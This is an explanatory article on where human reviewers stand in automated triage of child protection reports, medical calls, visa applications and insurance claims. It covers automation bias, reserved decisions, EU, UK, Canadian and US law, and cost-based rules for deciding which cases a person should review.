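# Human override and reserved decisions in automated triage

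## How automated triage works and where people enter it

Triage means sorting incoming cases by urgency, risk or route before anyone has examined them fully. The medical practice goes back to surgeons of the Napoleonic wars, who treated the wounded in order of severity, regardless of rank. Emergency departments and nurses on telephone lines sort patients in much the same way today. Triage is also common outside medicine. Child protection hotlines sort reports of abuse, visa offices sort applications, and health insurers sort claims.

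In automated triage, software does some or all of the sorting. At first contact, when a call, patient, report or application enters the system, the software gives the case a score, a category or a place in a queue. This often also determines whether a person will look at the case. An auto-closed case is one that the system closes, or ranks so low that nobody opens it. Human review protects only the cases that reach a reviewer, so the reviewer's place in the sequence affects which cases are protected.

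### One report, from call to finding

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the whole sequence for child protection in a large county in the western United States. When a teacher calls the county hotline about a pupil, for example, a hotline worker takes down the details and opens a referral, the record that everyone later in the process will read. A hotline supervisor then does a rough first sort, sending a report of an infant locked in a car straight to the caseworker on duty or the police, and a caller who only wanted information to another office. The supervisor also consults a colleague and settles the referrals that do not meet the state's conditions for team screening, which are about a quarter of all hotline calls.

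The rest go to a screening team of one lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who meet for an hour and discuss up to four referrals. A full team therefore spends about one staff hour on each. The team reads the caller's account, the family's earlier referrals and any criminal or court records. From December 2021 the lead supervisor also had a dashboard showing a risk score from 1 to 20, coloured from green to red.

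The team can screen the report out, which closes it without an investigation, or screen it in. A screened-in report goes either to an informal family assessment or to a formal investigation, and the team sets a deadline of three or five days for a caseworker to meet the child. The caseworker has 60 days to reach a determination. A formal finding of abuse usually puts the perpetrator on a state register, which can bar that person from certain jobs, and the agency may go to court to remove the child. Two screened-out reports within twelve months qualify the next report for team screening.

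People make every decision in this county, and the score only informs them. A more automated service has the same stages but routes cases by score: those above a threshold enter a reviewer's queue, and those below it end with a standard reply or no response. This removes the supervisor's first reading, so a person no longer sees every report, even briefly.

### Rules, statistical scores and language models

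The oldest kind of automated triage applies rules that people wrote in advance. Structured Decision Making, the most common tool in American child protection, adds and deducts points for attributes that a worker enters. Anyone can recompute the total by hand. But Haim and Vaithianathan point out that many states and counties use the same weights, typically without local validation. The total also depends on the worker's own judgment of the family.

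Statistical triage uses weights derived from past cases. The developers of the county's tool fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to about 221,500 records from 2010 to 2014 to estimate the probability that a child would be removed from home within 24 months. The model uses 460 variables, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child welfare services. Given a randomly chosen child who was later removed and one who was not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had already introduced a better-known tool of this kind in 2016.

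By design, the score leaves out the current allegation, so a first report about a family with no history can be grave and still score low. The score also predicts removal within two years, while the team must legally decide whether the child faces imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. The team can therefore add something the model lacks, provided its members read the caller's account.

Language models can use that account because they accept free text. In the simplest design, the model rates a case's urgency directly. *ALLMTS* (2026) reports that models used this way rated up to half of 50 telephone-nursing test scenarios too urgent. In the ALLMTS system, the model instead picks the guideline a nurse would use and answers its questions, and the first "yes" fixes the outcome, from ambulance to self-care. With this design, models rated at most 2% of the scenarios too urgent. However, the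 scenarios were few and curated, and the system's developers ran the test.

A live service in India has adopted a similar split. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model translates each message and extracts symptoms from a list that clinicians drew up, and 231 fixed rules then determine whether the message is an emergency. The earlier version, which left the verdict to the model, found 56.5% of the emergencies in a test set of 427 messages, while the new one found 81%. Most of the gain came from writing down the clinicians' rules, since a model that received the same rules in its instructions and gave the verdict itself did about as well (83.7%). The advantage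 of the split is that staff can trace mistakes. In one message, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted "severe hypertension", but the system missed the emergency because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. A clinician can widen that rule without changing the model.

Both systems work from a finished message or note. Much first contact, however, is a conversation in which the important fact may come late. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, gave six language models growing portions of nurse–patient conversations and asked for an urgency level at five points. They measured agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones.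 Three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. All six models had done considerably better on completed records, so a benchmark built from such records may be a poor measure of how a model performs during the call.

### Discretion at the front desk

Clerks, police officers and nurses were sorting people long before software did. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who constantly deal with citizens, work with considerable independence and can heavily affect those citizens' lives. His main examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. Street-level bureaucrats have too little time and information, so they rely on shortcuts. For example, an officer who breaks up a bar fight and cannot find out who started it may arrest both men.

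Some of Lipsky's observations apply almost unchanged to scored queues. He observed that juvenile court judges kept formal authority over their decisions but had in effect passed them to police and probation officers by relying on their undigested reports. He also expected officials under threat to take precautions more often than the facts warranted, because a single omission could be fatal. A designer who fears missing a single emergency has the same motive to set a system to rate too many cases as urgent.

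*Rationing Services*, a chapter of Lipsky's later book on the subject, covers intake. Demand for a free service has no theoretical limit, so agencies ration it, often through inconvenience. One welfare office in New York shut its doors at noon once it had as many applicants as its staff could process that day. Some housing inspectors telephoned complainants when the complainants were likely to be out, or came late to appointments. In Boston, inspectors could drop a case after three failed attempts, which for the tenant had the same effect as an automatic closure. Even a first-come, first-served queue works against people with extraordinary needs, because it has no way to identify them. Police and emergency services therefore deliberately look for signs of urgency.

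The case for automating some of triage is that it makes decisions more consistent. Discretion lets officials respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw, but it also makes the outcome depend on which official takes the call. Software removes much of this variation, but it also removes that flexibility unless a person can still depart from its output.

### An invented intake service

The arithmetic here uses an invented service with invented figures. The service receives 10,000 contacts a month, of which 300 are urgent. Its system sorts the contacts into three bands by score, and a review takes six minutes.

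| Score band | Contacts a month | Urgent contacts | Share urgent | Hours to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 90 | 3% | 300 |
| High | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 1,000 |

The staff have 400 hours a month for reviews, enough for 4,000 contacts, and they spend those hours on the middle and high bands. As a result, they review 270 of the 300 urgent contacts, and nobody opens the other 30. The reviewers may not recognise all 270 as urgent.

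Those 30 are cases of under-triage, which means rating a case less urgent than it is. Over-triage is the reverse error, and it includes the 820 contacts in the high band that are not urgent. The two errors harm different people. In child protection, as Haim and Vaithianathan describe it, a missed case can end in a child's death and in public blame for the agency, which gives the agency a reason to investigate too much. A needless investigation burdens and stigmatizes a family, and few outsiders hear of it.

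The table can list the 30 urgent contacts in the low band only because the example assumes them. A real service that never opens its low-band contacts cannot directly count how many are urgent.

### Five places where a person can stand

"Human oversight" can refer to at least five different jobs. In practice, they differ in what happens when the person is absent, busy or inattentive.

| Position | What the person does | What happens if nobody acts |
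|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Reads the case and the system's output, then decides | The case waits |
| Approving | Accepts or rejects a decision that the system proposes | The case waits |
| Vetoing a default | Stops or changes a decision before it takes effect | The system's decision takes effect |
| Checking a sample | Re-examines some of the system's decisions | The decisions stand and their error rate stays unknown |
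| Hearing an appeal | Reopens a decision when someone contests it | The decision stands |

Deciding with advice and approving are both gates, meaning that a case cannot go on, or cannot be closed, until a person has decided. The county's screening team decides with advice, starting from the caller's account and treating the score as one more item, whereas an approver starts from the system's answer and has to find a reason to reject it. At a discretionary gate, the person may also decide on grounds that are not in the system, such as the fear in a caller's voice. A reserved decision, which the system may inform but not take, needs a gate of some kind.

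A veto takes less reviewer time because the work continues without the reviewer, but this also makes it less effective when reviewers have too much to check. Suppose the invented service listed its 6,000 low-band contacts on a screen and let reviewers stop any closure. Reading the list would take 600 hours, and the other two bands already use all 400 available hours. Nearly every closure would therefore go through unread, even though people would nominally oversee all 10,000 contacts.

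One service may also give people several roles. At Noora Health, the emergency label stands unless a nurse changes it, which gives the nurse something close to a veto, but the nurse still decides what to advise the family.

Reviewers who check a sample of the cases the system closed can correct mistakes only in that sample. The check is useful because, if they draw the sample at random, they can estimate how many urgent cases the system is missing, and none of the other four positions provides this estimate.

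To appeal, the person affected has to learn of the decision, believe it is wrong and have the means to contest it. Lipsky's chapter on rationing lists transcripts, travel and lost wages among the costs. An agency that accepts complaints only in writing deters frivolous complaints, but also people who would have complained if it were easier. Appeals are likely to catch over-triage more often than under-triage, because parents know when an investigator has visited them, but a small child does not know that the hotline closed a report about them.

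### Overrides, automation bias and algorithm aversion

An override is a person's decision that differs from the system's recommendation or default, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Between June 2026, when Noora Health's new system went live, and the publication of the results, the system flagged 28,535 messages as emergencies, and nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. That figure measures how often nurses disagreed with the system, not how often it was wrong. When two clinicians labelled the test messages, they judged 38% of the system's flags to be false alarms. The two figures aren't directly comparable because live traffic differs from the test set. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' marks as a noisy signal, since nurses under time pressure make mistakes. The two clinicians also agreed with each other on only 83% of the messages.

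Reviewers can err through automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which separates two forms. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, for instance by sending an ambulance when the caller's own words show that none is needed. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Participants in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error. At intake, omission errors are harder to notice because a low score looks like the absence of a problem.

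The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm outperform the person. They studied forecasting, and triage may differ. If it does, intake work could well make the aversion worse. Reviewers at the invented service open 3,730 contacts a month that turn out not to be urgent, and they never see the 5,970 that the system was right to leave in the low band.

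## Which decisions to reserve for a person

Staff at the invented service can review only 4,000 of the 10,000 contacts that arrive each month, so the service cannot reserve every decision for a person. Each reserved decision takes reviewer time, which is justified only where the reviewer protects someone whom neither the system nor a later stage would protect. The tests below help to find those decisions. They apply to individual decisions rather than whole systems, because the same hotline software might safely open a referral and move it up the queue but be unfit to close it.

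### What happens after a mistake

The most obvious reason to reserve a decision is that a mistake would do irreversible harm. One example is the pregnant woman whose blood pressure of 167 was missed by Noora Health's rules. If a service tells her that her message is not urgent and she has a seizure that night, correcting the label in the morning does not help her. If a visa application is in the wrong queue, an officer who spots the error can move it. The applicant has usually lost only some weeks, though one who hoped to attend a funeral will have missed it. The choice to reserve a decision therefore depends on whether anyone is likely to notice a mistake before the harm occurs.

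Some decisions also end all scrutiny of the case. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan describe, a caseworker meets the child within days of a screen-in and can find out if the team was wrong. Nobody visits after a screen-out, so an error there stays hidden unless somebody calls again. Similarly, in medical triage, a nurse may see a patient who was rated too low get worse in the emergency department's waiting room, but cannot see a caller who follows advice to stay at home.

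An appeal can make up for the lack of an earlier review, but only if the person affected can use it. Visa applicants often cannot. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the Canadian immigration department's published assessment of its visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The applicants could not see the grounds for decisions, so they tried to work them out from one another's cases. Immigration lawyers had also complained that officers using Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses application files, were sending refusals in standard wording with little connection to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook makes no decisions itself, but an applicant who receives a generic refusal still does not know what to dispute. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, so the discussions cannot show how common the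 problem is.

### Where the system lacks what it needs

A person can add something to a decision when the deciding facts are not in the records. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this at Georgia State University, which had randomly assigned 520 students to intensive advising and 517 to ordinary advising. Advisers in the intensive group had software that predicted academic risk. They held 5,269 meetings and logged which of 20 standard actions they took, such as telling a student to correct a schedule or see an instructor.

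The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and test scores. If students who received a given action later did better or worse than those who did not, the adviser may have acted on information outside the data. Five actions passed this test, which an action would pass by chance about one time in 20. The researchers therefore estimate that advisers plausibly used such outside information to target about two in three interventions. The advisers' notes fit this reading, as they mention money trouble, personal circumstances and career plans.

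The test is fairly weak, however. An action that helps every student equally would also pass, even if advisers handed it out at random, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational records alone cannot settle the question. They also had no access to the risk predictions that the advisers had seen. Still, the study shows that the advisers' advantage probably came from meeting the students. A reviewer who sees only the file that the system has already scored has no such contact with the caller. Reserving a decision on this ground therefore makes sense only if the reviewer can listen to the call, read the caller's own account or ring back. If staff can instead record the missing fact in a form that the system can use, this reason for reserving the decision may no longer apply.

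Other decisions need a person because the rule itself requires judgment. Suppose a benefits agency may close an application when the applicant misses an interview without good cause. Software can establish that she missed it, but an official has to decide whether a sick child or a cancelled bus counts as good cause, and give reasons. A model trained on old rulings could predict what officials usually decide, but the applicant could not contest a prediction the way she could contest an official's reasons. Deadlines and income limits require no judgment. A designer should examine each condition in a rule separately, because the same rule often includes some conditions that require judgment and some that don't.

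Statistical systems also have little relevant data when a case is unlike past ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of consumer credit, where lenders have thinner and noisier histories for groups they seldom served in the past. A model's predictions about applicants from those groups are therefore more likely to be uncertain. The system can withhold an uncertain prediction and leave the whole decision to a person, which the article calls selective abstention.

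Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things, though. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an event the probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. In the invented service's low band, where 0.5% of contacts are urgent, a model that gave each contact that probability would have an entropy of about 0.05. By this measure, the system's predictions are most certain in the band that nobody reads. Missing records can also make a prediction look certain. The county's model relies mainly on past contact with child welfare services, so a family that has just moved from another state may look like one with a clean record. A designer who wants people to see unfamiliar cases needs separate triggers for them, such as missing records or a language that the system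 handles badly.

### One-sided automation

Most of these tests weigh more heavily against automatic refusals and closures than against automatic approvals and escalations. This is the argument for one-sided automation, where the system may grant a request or escalate a case on its own, but only a person may refuse or close one. A health insurer's software, for example, could approve a scan at once and send every doubtful request to a doctor. A patient who gets the scan has nothing to appeal, and if the approval was wrong, the insurer bears most of the cost.

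The arrangement works less well when there is not enough favourable treatment for everyone. Suppose the invented service has 500 same-day appointments a month, and its system books them for high-band contacts in order of arrival. At the high band's rate of 18%, about 90 appointments go to urgent contacts and 410 to non-urgent ones. The other 210 urgent contacts get no same-day appointment, although nobody refused them. If reviewers read the high and middle bands before anyone booked an appointment, they would see 270 urgent contacts and could book them all, provided they recognised each one as urgent. When places are scarce, automatically granting one person a place also denies it to someone else, so the designer should apply the same tests to automatic grants as to open refusals.

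In child protection, it is unclear which treatment is favourable, because escalating a report may protect a child but also exposes the parents to an investigation. Software that could open investigations but never close reports would favour the child and automate a serious burden on families. It would be safer to let the software escalate a report to a human reader but not directly to a home visit.

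### Cases that must go forward

The opposite approach is a compulsory referral rule, which stops even the reviewer from closing certain cases. Any case that meets a stated condition goes to the next stage, whatever its score or the reviewer's opinion. An ambulance service might send a crew to every caller who reports that someone has stopped breathing. The county has a milder rule. After two reports have been screened out, the next one must go to the screening team for another look, but the rule doesn't require an investigation.

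Rules that stop reviewers from dismissing a case suit conditions where a single miss would be grave and where reviewers have reasons to let a case pass, such as a long queue or a caller who has rung ten times before about minor problems. The trigger has to be a fact anyone can check, such as an age, a symptom or a number of earlier reports. If the trigger is "serious concern", the reviewer regains discretion by deciding whether the concern is serious. A high score can also be the trigger, but then nobody can stop a case that the system has overrated.

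Compulsory referral prevents good refusals as well as bad ones. The crew sets out even if the caller adds a minute later that the patient has sat up and is talking. Each such rule also takes capacity from other cases, so a service can sustain only a few.

### The objection that discretion is inconsistent

Reserving decisions for a person brings back some of the variation that automation removed. The two clinicians who labelled Noora Health's test messages disagreed on about one in six.

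Sargeant and colleagues object that selective abstention splits applicants into two tracks. Those whose outcomes the model can easily predict get quick decisions made with its help, while the others wait longer and depend on the judgment of an individual loan officer. If the second group consists disproportionately of people from under-represented groups, two equally creditworthy applicants may go through different procedures only because the model had less data on one of them. They argue that this can count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination. Their lender is hypothetical and their argument is legal, so they do not show how often loan officers would decide worse than the model.

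One reply is that consistency is only as valuable as the rule the system applies. Noora Health's rule on severe hypertension treated all women outside the high-risk group alike and was wrong about all of them. When two nurses disagree about a message, at least someone has a chance to notice a problem.

The person can also decide with the system's help. Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the reviewer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to defend in law because the prediction is available in every case, though it still carries some risk of discrimination. They leave open whether it improves decisions. A reviewer may follow a flagged prediction anyway, and people often misread information about uncertainty.

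The objection does hold where none of the tests applies. If the records are complete, the rule is mechanical, the case is ordinary and the applicant can easily get a mistake corrected, a human decision adds delay and variation but very little else. Reserving such decisions also takes up time that reviewers need for harder ones.

### The invented service's three bands

One-sided automation of the high band, in which the system escalates every contact without a review, is reasonable only if the next stage takes little staff time and does no harm, such as a call back from a nurse. Otherwise a person should decide. Escalating all 1,000 high-band contacts automatically would free 100 hours a month. Reviewers could spend those hours on 1,000 low-band contacts and would find about five urgent ones at that band's average rate. But 820 high-band contacts that are not urgent would also go on to the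 next stage. If that stage is a two-hour visit, they would take up 1,640 hours, and in child protection they would mean 820 needless visits to families.

The case for a gate is stronger in the middle band. About 3% of these contacts are urgent, which is too many for the service to close them unread, and the caller's own words may well include the deciding fact. The staff have the 300 hours needed to read them. The gate should be discretionary so that the reviewer can act on what the caller says.

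The tests also point towards reserving the closure of low-band cases for a person. Automatic closure ends all scrutiny of a case, the harm may be permanent if the case is urgent, and some of the people affected cannot complain. But a full review would take 600 hours, which the staff do not have, so if these closures were reserved, staff would just approve them without reading the cases.

It is better to change what a low rating does. The service can tell the caller which signs should prompt another call, give a phone number that reaches a person, and keep the contact open for two weeks so that a second call raises its priority. Scrutiny then doesn't end with a low rating, at least for callers who can call again.

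For people such as a small child whose neighbour rang once, the service can use a compulsory referral rule. Reviewers' time limits how broad that rule can be. Suppose it sends them 300 low-band contacts a month. Reviewing these takes 30 hours that would otherwise go to 300 middle-band contacts, of which nine are urgent on average. The rule therefore finds more urgent contacts than it loses only if more than nine of its 300 are urgent, a rate above 3%, which is six times the low band's average. A rule covering reports about children under one might reach that rate, but a rule covering reports about any child almost certainly would not.

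### Data protection law in the EU

Legislators have set their own criteria, which only partly match the tests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that rely on health data, as medical triage does, face tighter limits.

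The Court of Justice of the EU widened the meaning of "decision" in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for someone, and the lender then turned that person down. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender could not.

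Article 22 therefore covers some ranking and routing, but not all. If a system closes a request for urgent help and no person reads it, the closure probably has a significant enough effect to count. A score that reorders a queue probably does not count if someone then reads every case and decides independently. It is harder to tell whether Article 22 applies when a team nearly always follows the score. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying the judgment to a hotline's own score would extend it. The court's concern about a gap in protection may still apply there.

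Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would alter the article's present structure as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

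### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with ranking much more directly. It lists as high-risk any AI system that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that listens to queued calls and alerts the call-taker to those that seem life-threatening. It counts as high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. So does a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department. A provider cannot avoid the classification by adding a human reviewer, because it depends on the system's purpose.

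Software that transcribes panicked calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, nor is software that schedules ordinary medical appointments. Software that uses keywords to help judge severity is high-risk. The Act allows exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, provided the system does not profile people. However, the European Commission would assess linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A European emergency service that copied Noora Health's design could therefore not exempt its language model by arguing that the model only extracts symptoms while a separate set of rules does the triage.

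Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require a person to decide every case, so an emergency service could comply while letting software order its queue, as long as staff were able to step in. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

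These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, including those for emergency calls, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. Some patient triage software is legally a medical device and may come under the later date. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An older system in a private hospital could therefore stay exempt until its design changes significantly.

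Child protection hotlines do not fit the emergency category well. The guidelines suggest interpreting "emergency calls" in line with EU telecoms law, which refers to people seeking emergency relief from a recognised answering point. A teacher's report about a neglected pupil may not fit that description. The hotline's software could still fall under another heading on the list, for example if the police use it to assess who is at risk of becoming a victim of crime.

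### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Having a person approve each output without thinking about it may therefore not be enough.

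The Act also loosened the restriction itself. An organisation may fully automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law therefore usually guarantees an appeal rather than a gate. Decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, face stricter conditions, so the rules for much of medical triage remain closer to the old restriction.

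The Act's rule covers ranking and routing only when they amount to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Act does not list triage as such a decision, though ministers can make regulations on which effects count as significant and what human involvement counts as meaningful. A rule of this kind also depends on reviewers being able to do the job. Sargeant and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on this when reviewers lack training, time or information about the case. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, has criticised oversight laws in general on similar grounds.

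### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closest to the test of whether harm can be undone. A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Das and colleagues describe this as a questionnaire about such things as access to services, sensitive data and human oversight, with weighted answers that place the system at one of four impact levels. The effects range from brief and reversible at the lowest level to irreversible at the highest. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

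The Directive covers ranking and routing because it applies to systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. The immigration department, for instance, completed an assessment for the system that triages its visa applications. But the Directive's requirement for a human decision applies to the final outcome. Even at the upper levels, where an official may have to sign a refusal, software can determine how long the applicant waits.

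### State laws on health insurance in the United States

Some American states let only clinicians deny care on medical grounds. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers' software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Individual review matters because insurers' doctors have been accused of approving denials in batches.

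Both laws allow one-sided automation, since neither requires a doctor to review approvals. They also generally don't cover ranking or routing, so an insurer may let software pay some claims at once and send the rest to a doctor. California's ban on delay could apply to some ranking, however. If software puts a request at the back of the queue because it rates the treatment as less necessary, a patient could argue that it has delayed care on medical grounds. A patient couldn't make that argument under Arizona's law, because the insurer's duty begins only when it is about to deny a claim.

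## Choosing by score which cases a person sees

Most of these laws concern who makes a decision, and leave services to choose which cases their reviewers read when there isn't time for all of them. Services usually choose by score. A sensible threshold depends on how much work a review takes, how much harm a miss does and how often a reviewer would notice the problem. Newer methods also estimate whether a person would do better than the system on each case.

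### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the system will close a contact unless a person reads it. The review pays if

*p* × *r* × *M* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the contact is urgent, *r* is the reviewer's chance of recognising an urgent contact, *M* is the cost of a miss and *c* is the cost of the review. The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average.

If an hour of staff time costs 60 euros, a six-minute review at the invented service costs 6 euros. We assume reviewers recognise 90% of the urgent contacts they read.

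| Score band | Share urgent | Reviews per urgent contact found | Review pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 222 | 1,333 euros |
| Middle | 3% | 37 | 222 euros |
| High | 18% | 6 | 37 euros |

A missed emergency can end in death or lasting injury, so on almost any valuation its average cost is above 1,333 euros. A cautious figure is 5,000 euros, since some callers ring again in time. At that figure, reading the whole low band would cost 36,000 euros a month, find 27 of its 30 urgent contacts and prevent harm worth 135,000 euros. By the cost rule, staff should therefore read all three bands, and only a shortage of hours keeps them from reading the low one.

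A manager who says that low-band reviews aren't worthwhile may therefore either value a miss at less than 1,333 euros or be short of staff. If she is short of staff, the calculation supports adding more, because an extra hour costs 60 euros and prevents harm worth 225 euros even in the low band.

The result depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they recognise only half of the urgent contacts, the low band's threshold rises from 1,333 to 2,400 euros. False alarms also raise the threshold. If reviewers wrongly escalate one in ten non-urgent contacts, and each needless two-hour visit costs 120 euros, low-band reviews pay for themselves only when a miss costs more than about 3,990 euros. At 5,000 euros per miss, they still narrowly pay for themselves.

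Reviews also differ in length, so a service short of reviewer time should rank contacts by the harm prevented per minute. If a miss costs 5,000 euros and false alarms are ignored, reviewing a middle-band contact that needs a half-hour call is worth 4.50 euros a minute, barely more than the 3.75 euros for a low-band contact that takes six minutes.

### Chow's reject rule

Statisticians have a similar rule for software that may decline to answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Under Chow's rule, the software declines to answer when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 euros and a human review costs 6 euros, the software refers every case where its best answer has more than a 6% chance of being wrong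 to a person.

Triage has two kinds of error with different costs, which gives two thresholds. Closing a contact unread costs *p* × 5,000 euros on average, and escalating it unread costs (1 − *p*) × 120 euros. A 6-euro review is cheaper than both when *p* is between 0.12% and 95%. The average *p* in each of the service's three bands falls within that range.

But this calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Escalating a high-band contact unread costs 98.40 euros on average, because 82% of the visits are needless. If the reviewer misjudges one in ten urgent contacts and one in ten non-urgent ones, reviewing costs an average of 105.84 euros: 6 for the reading, 90 for missed urgent contacts and 9.84 for needless visits. On these figures, the service should escalate the high band unread, provided it has staff for the 1,640 hours of needless visits. If a miss costs less than about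 4,590 euros, reviewing becomes cheaper again. A good routing rule should therefore use estimates of both the reviewer's errors and the system's.

### Predicting who will be wrong

Deferral means the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In learning to defer, developers use past cases to train the system to choose which cases to pass on.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that predicting well and knowing which cases to leave to a person are separate tasks. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. One neural network judged whether the patient needed a specialist. Two smaller networks estimated how likely the first network and a doctor each were to be wrong about each image. The researchers ranked the images by the difference between these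 estimates, gave the software the images where it had the greatest advantage over a doctor, and spread the doctors' effort over the rest. If the software took half the images, each remaining image could get two doctors' opinions for the same total effort.

They tested this on images that several doctors had graded separately and then settled by discussion. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the software's was 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the overall error rate to about 3.5%. Although the software was better on average, doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images. The researchers could also pick out 44% of the images on which the software made no errors.

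Ranking by the true error rates, which nobody would know in practice, worked much better than ranking by the predicted ones. Raghu and colleagues therefore suggested that better routing might improve results more than small gains in diagnosis. Their error rates are from 2019 models. They also simulated the human effort using grades doctors had already given, so no doctor worked through the harder queue that the method would create.

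### The best policy under a cap

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved which division is best when people can take only a limited share of the cases. Let *x* be the information about a case, *y* the truth, *m*(*x*) the model's answer and *h* the person's answer. The loss ℓ is a number that grows with the seriousness of an error. The expected advantage of using a person is

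D(*x*) = E[ ℓ(*m*(*x*), *y*) − ℓ(*h*, *y*) | *x* ]

where E[… | *x*] is the average over all cases with the same information, including any disagreement among reviewers. The best policy sends a case to a person if D(*x*) > *t* and otherwise leaves it to the model. If people can take at most a share *b* of the cases, *t* is the number, zero or above, that minimises

*t* × *b* + E[ max(D(*x*) − *t*, 0) ]

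If reviewers have time for every case they would handle better than the model, *t* is zero. Otherwise, *t* rises until the cases scoring above it fit within the cap.

In an invented example with five cases and a cap of 40%, people can take two of the cases. The loss here is the chance of an error.

| Case | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
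| A | 2% | 6% | −4 |
| B | 48% | 46% | 2 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| D | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| E | 10% | 3% | 7 |

The policy sends C and D to a person, since any threshold from 7 points to just under 15 selects exactly those two. This leaves 0.75 expected errors across the five cases. Deferring the two cases with the highest model error, B and C, would leave 0.88. Reviewing case B gains almost nothing because the person, like the model, is close to guessing. Without a cap, people would take B, C, D and E, leaving 0.66 expected errors. If people took all five, 0.70 would remain, because the model is better than a person on case A.

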